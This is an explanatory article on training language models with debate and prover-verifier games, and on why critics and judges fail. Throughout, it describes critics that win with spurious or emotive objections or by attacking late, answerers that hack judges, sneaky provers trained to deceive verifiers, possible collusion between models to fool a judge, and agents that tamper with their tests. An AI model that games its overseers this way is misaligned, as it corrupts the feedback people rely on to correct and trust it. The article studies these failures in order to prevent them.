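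An instruction is easier to override than a goal acquired in training, and Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. The players were also still competing for votes. Two models that shared a goal could work together to fool the judge, for example if the critic held back its best objections. Kenton and colleagues therefore propose starting debate training before the models are misaligned enough to do this.

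### A critic paid to tell the truth

The critic's reward levelled off early, possibly because the critic couldn't get any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To test this, Kenton and colleagues trained critics on solutions from a fixed Gemini 2.5 Flash model, this time using the correct answers in the reward.

One critic was rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. Another had to persuade the judge to reach the right verdict by defending correct solutions and attacking wrong ones, and it improved only slowly. So the model could learn to recognise errors but had difficulty getting the judge to agree.

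The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be reluctant to change its first impression. Such reluctance would contrast with Elasky and colleagues' study, where the judges seemed to accept the critic's claims without checking them. Either problem would limit debate, which works only if the judge accepts good objections and rejects bad ones. These problems may help explain why debate closed less than half of the gap to training on correct answers, though the researchers say they don't know the reason.

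### Other methods that failed

The researchers tried two methods that had no critic and used less compute, and both did worse than letting the judge grade a single solution. This makes debate more interesting, because it shows that not every extra structure around the judge helps.

In the first, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem, and the preferred one earned a reward of 1 and the other 0. The comparison was meant to let a correct solution expose the flaws in a wrong one. Instead, the model learned to hack the judge faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. When both solutions are wrong, this method still gives one of them the full reward. Comparisons worked better than single scores in the red-team game AdvGame, so their effect seems to depend on the task.

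The second method required numbered steps of limited length, so that the judge could check them one by one. Accuracy peaked lower and later fell faster. The researchers speculate that the model put effort into the format that could have gone into the mathematics.

In early tests, debate also failed when it allowed draws or used a critic that didn't learn. Each variation worked about as well as having no critic, or worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train along with the answerer. The answerer can presumably learn which errors a fixed critic misses, much as it learns the weaknesses of a fixed judge.

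### Why the critic needs a word limit

All successful debate runs restricted the critic. In early experiments without a word limit, the judge favoured long critiques, so critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. When the judge rejects nearly every answer, the acceptance gap is close to zero.

The critic also benefits from going second, because the answerer has to write something that will survive any critique. Some advantage of this kind helps because it forces the answerer to justify its work, but only if the critic's success depends on whether the answer is wrong.

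The limits of 50, 100 and 150 words applied only to the visible critique, and the critic's private reasoning had no length limit. A critic that exceeded the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess. With the 150-word limit, critiques became more aggressive and the critic sometimes dominated, but the answerer's accuracy remained stable.

Kenton and colleagues expect judge hacking by default, based on the runs without a limit. Another team ran similar experiments with a Qwen model, and answers improved, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques.

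A word limit also excludes some good objections. In the debate over the smallest value, the error could be explained in one sentence, but an error spread across a long program might take a page. The researchers want to find other ways to balance the game, such as a stronger judge, different debate rules, or better instructions for the judge. They also needed the correct answers to see that accuracy was collapsing. Without those answers, a developer would have to notice from the critiques and win rates that a limit was too loose.

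### What about tasks with no final answer?

Debate would be most useful for tasks such as judging research or summarising long documents, where nobody can look up the answer. Competition mathematics probably makes debate look better than it would on these tasks, because the judge in the study can often work out the answer itself, and doing the calculation usually exposes a false objection to it. The judge may have no comparable way to check a false objection to an essay's argument. The runs with the weakened judge come closer to this situation, and in those runs the critic's bluffs often worked.

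The mathematics task may be harder in one respect, though. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. Even after a critic finds a real error, the judge may have to solve the whole problem. In the theory of debate, one refuted step is enough to lose. A task that rewarded sound reasoning could follow this rule more closely, which would give a critic that found a real error a stronger case.

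The criteria for success can also be incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies training in which a model grades answers against a list of requirements (a rubric). Stronger graders reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, graders using it rated the trained model higher, while judges without it rated the original model higher. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant.

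If the judge is told to follow the rubric, a critic gains no votes by pointing out a factual error that the rubric doesn't cover, even though that might help. Training will therefore teach the critic to raise other objections. Debate can make a judge better at applying a standard, but someone still has to choose a standard that covers what matters.

To test debate on such tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest training a small policy with a small judge, then measuring the results with a more capable model that isn't used in training. This would reveal errors that only the small judge makes, but not errors that both judges share, which may be common if the judges come from the same model family.

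The researchers hope more broadly that fewer mistakes in the reward will prevent models from forming bad habits. For example, a coding agent that earns rewards for tampering with its tests might learn to cheat in other situations. So far they have measured only final answers and the judge's verdicts, so the effect of debate on such habits is untested.

No independent replication appears to have come out by early October 2026. An exact replication would be difficult because the problems and training algorithm are proprietary. But another team could run the missing control on public models and problems by training one model with the judge alone and another with debate, with the same learning rate and number of updates to the answerer.

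## How do critics learn to win without finding errors, and what stops them?

A critic in a constant-sum debate earns nothing when the judge accepts an answer, even if the answer is right. It can raise its reward by finding more real errors or by getting the judge to reject correct answers. Word limits mostly prevented the second method in the Google DeepMind runs. When another research team ran similar training on open models, the critic learned to win by attacking everything.

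### Harsh criticism and late attacks

Two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B debated solutions to the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition math problems. In a two-turn debate, the answerer gave a solution and the critic attacked it. A four-turn debate added a reply from the answerer and a final response from the critic. Each turn could be up to 768 tokens long, several times the limits in the DeepMind runs. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, and the team repeated the runs with Qwen3-30B-A3B itself as the judge. For comparison, the team also trained the answerer on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and on the correct answers.

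Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate did better than the judge alone but worse than training on correct answers. With the stronger judge, the four methods performed about the same, probably because its verdicts were nearly perfect from the start, even without a critic. The ranking is tentative because the main plots show a single random seed and the team put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the judge alone.

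In the four-turn debates, the Llama judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language, repeating that it was incomplete or fell short of a proof whether or not it contained an error. The team calls this a spurious critique.

The critic also learned to say in its first turn that the solution looked correct, then call it wrong in its last turn. This presumably works because the answerer replies only once, between those turns, before the critic has raised any objection.

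### Why the answers kept improving

The acceptance gap explains how answers can improve while verdicts get worse, as these invented numbers show:

| Stage | Correct answers | Accepted if correct | Accepted if wrong | Gap | Answerer's average reward | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 78% |
| Later | 70% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 55% |
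| Critic nearly always wins | 70% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 31% |

Between the first two stages, the judge's accuracy falls by 23 points and the answerer's reward drops by more than half, but a correct answer still earns 0.30 more than a wrong one. A developer who watched only the reward would wrongly think the answerer was getting worse. In the DeepMind runs without a critic, the same developer would wrongly think it was getting better.

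Improvement stops once the critic can defeat correct and wrong answers equally often, and it may slow well before that. The team ran eight debates per question and compared each answerer's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose four of the answers are right, and the judge accepts 2% of right answers and no wrong ones. Right answers are still accepted more often than wrong ones, but 92% of such groups would contain no accepted answer and so give the answerer nothing to learn from.

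The experiments don't show how close the Llama judge came to this point. Some of the rise in accuracy might also be unrelated to the verdicts, since certain older Qwen models improved at mathematics even when rewarded at random. The gain was smaller with the judge alone, which is some evidence against this.

### Pay, speaking order and tone

The team attributes the spurious critiques mainly to how the critic is rewarded. The critic gains reward when a spurious critique succeeds and loses nothing when it fails. Instructions to be honest do little to counter this incentive, as Kenton and colleagues found when their "Honest Broker" stopped conceding.

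The critic also benefited from speaking last in both formats, because it could make false claims that nobody could then correct. In the DeepMind runs with a rebuttal, the answerer spoke last, and the critic's made-up claims had less effect on a weakened judge. This suggests the order matters, though the two studies also used different models and length limits.

How quickly the strategy succeeded depended on how easily strong language swayed the judge. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the same pattern appeared more slowly and weakly. A better judge may therefore delay the problem without removing it, because the critic's incentive stays the same.

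The judge's instructions may have contributed too. The critic often complained that a solution wasn't a complete proof, which can be true even when the final answer is right. The judge chose among three verdicts, which the team isn't sure it defined well for these problems. If the instructions let a judge reject a correct answer for incomplete reasoning, a critic can win without saying anything false.

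None of these runs changed the pay, the order or the judge's instructions alone, so they can't show how much each contributed.

### Does the critic have to learn at all?

A critic can't learn these tricks if developers never train it. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tested how much a stronger critic adds by choosing among samples from existing models. Its best-of-n method is a cheap substitute for reinforcement learning:

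1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each solution. In some runs, it also writes 20 replies to each critique.
2. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, reads each combination and gives a probability that the solution is correct.
3. To simulate a stronger critic, the program draws m critiques of a solution and keeps the one that leaves the lowest probability. The average result over all possible draws becomes the solution's value.
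4. To simulate a stronger answerer, it draws n solutions and keeps the one with the highest value.
5. The correct answers show how often the chosen solution is right.

The program can calculate these averages without actually drawing. If there are N solutions and r is a solution's rank counted from the bottom, the chance of choosing it is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the chance of choosing the top one rises from 2% for n = 1 to 18% for n = 10.

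The main experiments used 28 problems: programming tasks, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and Lean proofs. Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on the programming tasks but raised it by about 20 points on the puzzles. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy. Letting the answerer reply raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. On programming and puzzles, a whole debate helped more than giving the answerer the same number of extra thinking tokens, but on Lean it helped less.

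Optimising the critic with m = 10 made almost no difference to average accuracy in any of the three areas. A follow-up analysis, posted under the study, suggests that extra critiques help mostly by making the judge's score steadier. Averaging the score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, but picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming tasks with a reply.

On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic did help, because it was better at finding inputs that break the program. In one, a walker starts at the centre of a star with N arms, each M steps long, and moves to a random neighbouring point at every step. The program must calculate the average number of steps the walker needs to visit every point. Sonnet guessed NM(NM + N − 1), which fits the sample case.

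In a weak critique, the critic tried two arms of length one, calculated 6 steps, and concluded that the formula worked there. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 steps for the same case and pointed out that the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample. The formula does fail on that input, but the correct figure is 5, since the walker needs one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. The critic won with a wrong calculation, which the judge could not check because it had to answer in one word without reasoning.

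The small effect of a stronger critic when choosing the best of ten responses may not hold in training. Best-of-ten selection can only pick responses that the original model already gives, one problem at a time, while reinforcement learning can find a trick on one problem and apply it to all the others. Only full training would show whether the answerer learns to exploit a fixed critic, and in the DeepMind experiments a fixed critic was no better than none. Arcadia Alignment also says its samples were too noisy to detect small benefits, and that a stronger critic might matter more once the answerer has begun to exploit the ordinary one.

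### A fine for false criticism, or a shared last word

The paper on the MATH debates suggests, but does not test, two changes to the rules. One is a large penalty for the critic if the answerer can show that a critique is spurious. Suppose the critic earns 1 for a rejection, an invented objection succeeds with probability f, and the answerer exposes it with probability d. With a penalty of k, the objection earns f − kd on average, so the critic loses on average by inventing it when k is greater than f/d.

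The penalty k can't be too large, because real objections sometimes look spurious. If a real objection succeeds with probability g and is penalised by mistake with probability e, it is worth making only while k is less than g/e. A workable penalty therefore lies between f/d and g/e, where f and d are the probabilities that a spurious objection succeeds and that it is penalised. With f = 0.4, d = 0.5, g = 0.8 and e = 0.1, any penalty between 0.8 and 8 would work. If d were only 0.04, the penalty would have to exceed 10, and the critic would then do better to withhold real objections too.

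The answerer has an incentive to call every critique spurious, so someone else has to decide which ones are. If the judge that gave the original verdict decides, it will probably miss many of the false objections that already misled it, which makes d small where the penalty is needed. The penalty therefore needs a check that is more reliable than the original verdict.

The other suggestion is to have both players write their closing statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. This takes away the critic's last word, and with it the benefit of agreeing first and attacking later. But the critic could still save a new accusation for its closing statement, where the answerer can't reply. The judge would have to disregard new claims at that stage, which may be difficult if strong language already sways it. The team doesn't know whether such changes would make the rules robust or just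 lead to subtler failures.

### Training the judge against a liar

These changes leave the judge as it is. In a prover-verifier game, the judge (the verifier) learns along with a player that tries to fool it. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the idea with small neural networks. The prover always argues for "yes", and the verifier tries to give the right answer. Their losses are

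verifier: −log P(correct answer), prover: −log P("yes"),

where P is the probability the verifier gives after reading the question and the prover's message. The players cooperate when the right answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no". The verifier's loss uses the correct answer for every training example.

In one test, the verifier had to determine the colour of a plus sign in each image while seeing only part of the image. The prover argued for one colour and could tell the verifier where to look. If the plus sign was that colour, the prover sent the plus sign's location. Otherwise, it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find.

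Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier still recognised every true "yes", and all of its "yes" verdicts were right. That figure fell to 99% when they searched directly for the most persuasive messages. But when a verifier had trained only with a cooperative prover, the new prover could get it to say "yes" to every "no" case. Judges trained without dishonest critics may be similarly easy to fool.

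The order in which the players commit to their strategies also matters. If the verifier commits first, before it knows the question, the Stackelberg equilibria are exactly the reliable arrangements, in which a prover can prove every true "yes" and no prover can prove a false one. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing, since the verifier would use any information to give the right answer. If both commit at once, a reliable arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

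Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, brought the game to language models at OpenAI. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, and a single prover that played either a helpful or a sneaky role. Each round had three steps:

1. The verifier starts from its original state and learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
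2. The prover also starts afresh. Its instructions assign it a role for each problem, and reinforcement learning rewards it for convincing solutions that are correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky one.
3. Solutions from the new prover go into the verifier's examples for the next round.

Let V′ be the amount by which the verifier's score for a solution exceeds the average score for that problem and role. If V′ is positive, the prover's reward is V′ when the solution fits its role and −V′ when it doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1. The researchers use the known answers to train the verifier and to decide whether each solution fits the prover's role.

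With each round, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. Verifiers also became harder to fool for new provers trained only to attack them. After the first round, these attackers found no weakness within 8,000 training steps in a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's power remained vulnerable until the fifth round. Training became unstable with an even smaller verifier, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, though better settings might have helped in both cases.

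Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged the helpful prover's work more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. A model trained only on correct answers was more accurate than the helpful prover, but its solutions became so hard to follow that people judged them less accurately than before. The sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study had design flaws.

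In one variation, the researchers gave the prover a fixed penalty for every solution that didn't fit its role, however convincing it was, and the verifier didn't consistently become harder to fool. They think the helpful and sneaky provers quickly drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without finding any errors. A debate judge could similarly learn to distrust capital letters and insults, and a critic could then fool it by making empty objections calmly. The experiment doesn't test whether a judge can learn to resist a dishonest critic, because the sneaky prover writes false solutions rather than false criticism of correct ones.

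### Checking whether the reported flaws exist

A grader can also invent flaws when it has no opponent to beat. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to read mathematical proofs, list their problems and give a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, or 0 for a fatal flaw. At first, the reward for a score s′ was

1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the score a mathematician gave. Unlike a debate critic, this verifier gains nothing by being harsh, since it loses as much for a score that is too low as for one that is equally too high. But the reward ignores the reasons for the score. For a proof that deserves 0, the verifier could invent a fatal flaw, miss the real one, and still earn the full reward.

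The researchers therefore added a second check, the meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The full training loop goes like this:

1. Mathematicians score a sample of model-written proofs, and a first verifier learns to predict those scores.
2. Mathematicians score the quality of that verifier's reports, and the meta-verifier learns to predict those scores.
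3. The verifier trains again. Its reward is now the reward for the score multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark for the report, so a report with invented flaws can earn nothing.
4. A generator, which starts as a copy of the verifier, learns to write proofs that the verifier scores highly. It also has to assess its own proof.
5. The new proofs become training material for the next verifier, and the cycle repeats.

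The generator's reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a mark for the self-assessment. That mark depends on whether the generator predicted the verifier's score and gave sound reasons. This is what it can earn if it uses the right format and gets full marks for its reasons:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
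| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that can't find a valid proof gets a higher reward for saying so than for presenting a flawed proof as correct. Before this training, the model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate verifier could easily find errors in them.

With the second check, the average quality rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave both quality ratings and also supplied the reward, so the verifier might have learned to get higher ratings without writing better reports. Ratings from mathematicians would be better evidence.

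The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. These results show the whole system can produce valid proofs, but they don't show how much the second check contributed. The system also used a lot of computing power. It started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds.

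Li and colleagues describe this method as debate-like because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Of the methods covered here, it comes closest to a tested penalty for false criticism. However, no model is rewarded at another's expense, so it doesn't show whether the same check would restrain a critic that is rewarded for every rejection.

*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the check to images and reports better results when the verifier marks a flaw with a box than when it describes the flaw in words, as long as the training objectives are kept separate. A box specifies where the flaw is, which leaves less room for vague criticism.

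Checks on false criticism matter even more when several verdicts have to agree. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a proof verifier with a similar second check, based on expert judgements, and accepts a proof only if all eight of the verifier's separate assessments accept it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each assessment accepts 95% of correct proofs and 60% of wrong ones. If the assessments are independent, all eight accept 66% of correct proofs and under 2% of wrong ones, so the gap between the two rates rises from 35 percentage points to about 65. But if false objections cut each assessment's acceptance rate to 70% for correct proofs and 30% for wrong ones, only 6% of correct proofs pass all eight, and the gap falls from 40 points to 6.

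### Where the labels come back in

The methods that train a judge all need outside information about which verdicts are right.

| Method | What learns | Human or ground-truth labels in training |
|---|---|---|
| Debates on MATH problems | Answerer and critic | None, as the correct answers only measure results (except in the comparison run that trains on them) |
| Anil and colleagues | Prover and verifier | The correct answer to every example, in the verifier's loss |
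| Kirchner and colleagues | Prover and verifier | The correct answer to every problem, in both players' training |
| Shao and colleagues | Verifier, meta-verifier and generator | Experts' scores for proofs and for reports about proofs |

Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful for problems where correct answers are hard to get. They suggest that a judge trained on problems with known answers might also work on those problems, but they didn't test this.

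Shao and colleagues went furthest in reducing the need for new labels. In their last two rounds of training, a program replaced the mathematicians. The verifier assessed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every report of a flaw. If enough of the reports with the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no reported flaw held up, the proof got a 1. The program discarded unclear cases.

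This relies on two observations, that repeated attempts are more likely to catch an error and that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. If each assessment had an independent 10% chance of noticing an error, 64 assessments would all miss it about once in 850 proofs. But if the verifier can't recognise a certain kind of error, more attempts won't help, and the next verifier will learn from a flawed proof labelled as correct. The researchers report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but a developer would have to repeat that human check as the proofs get harder.
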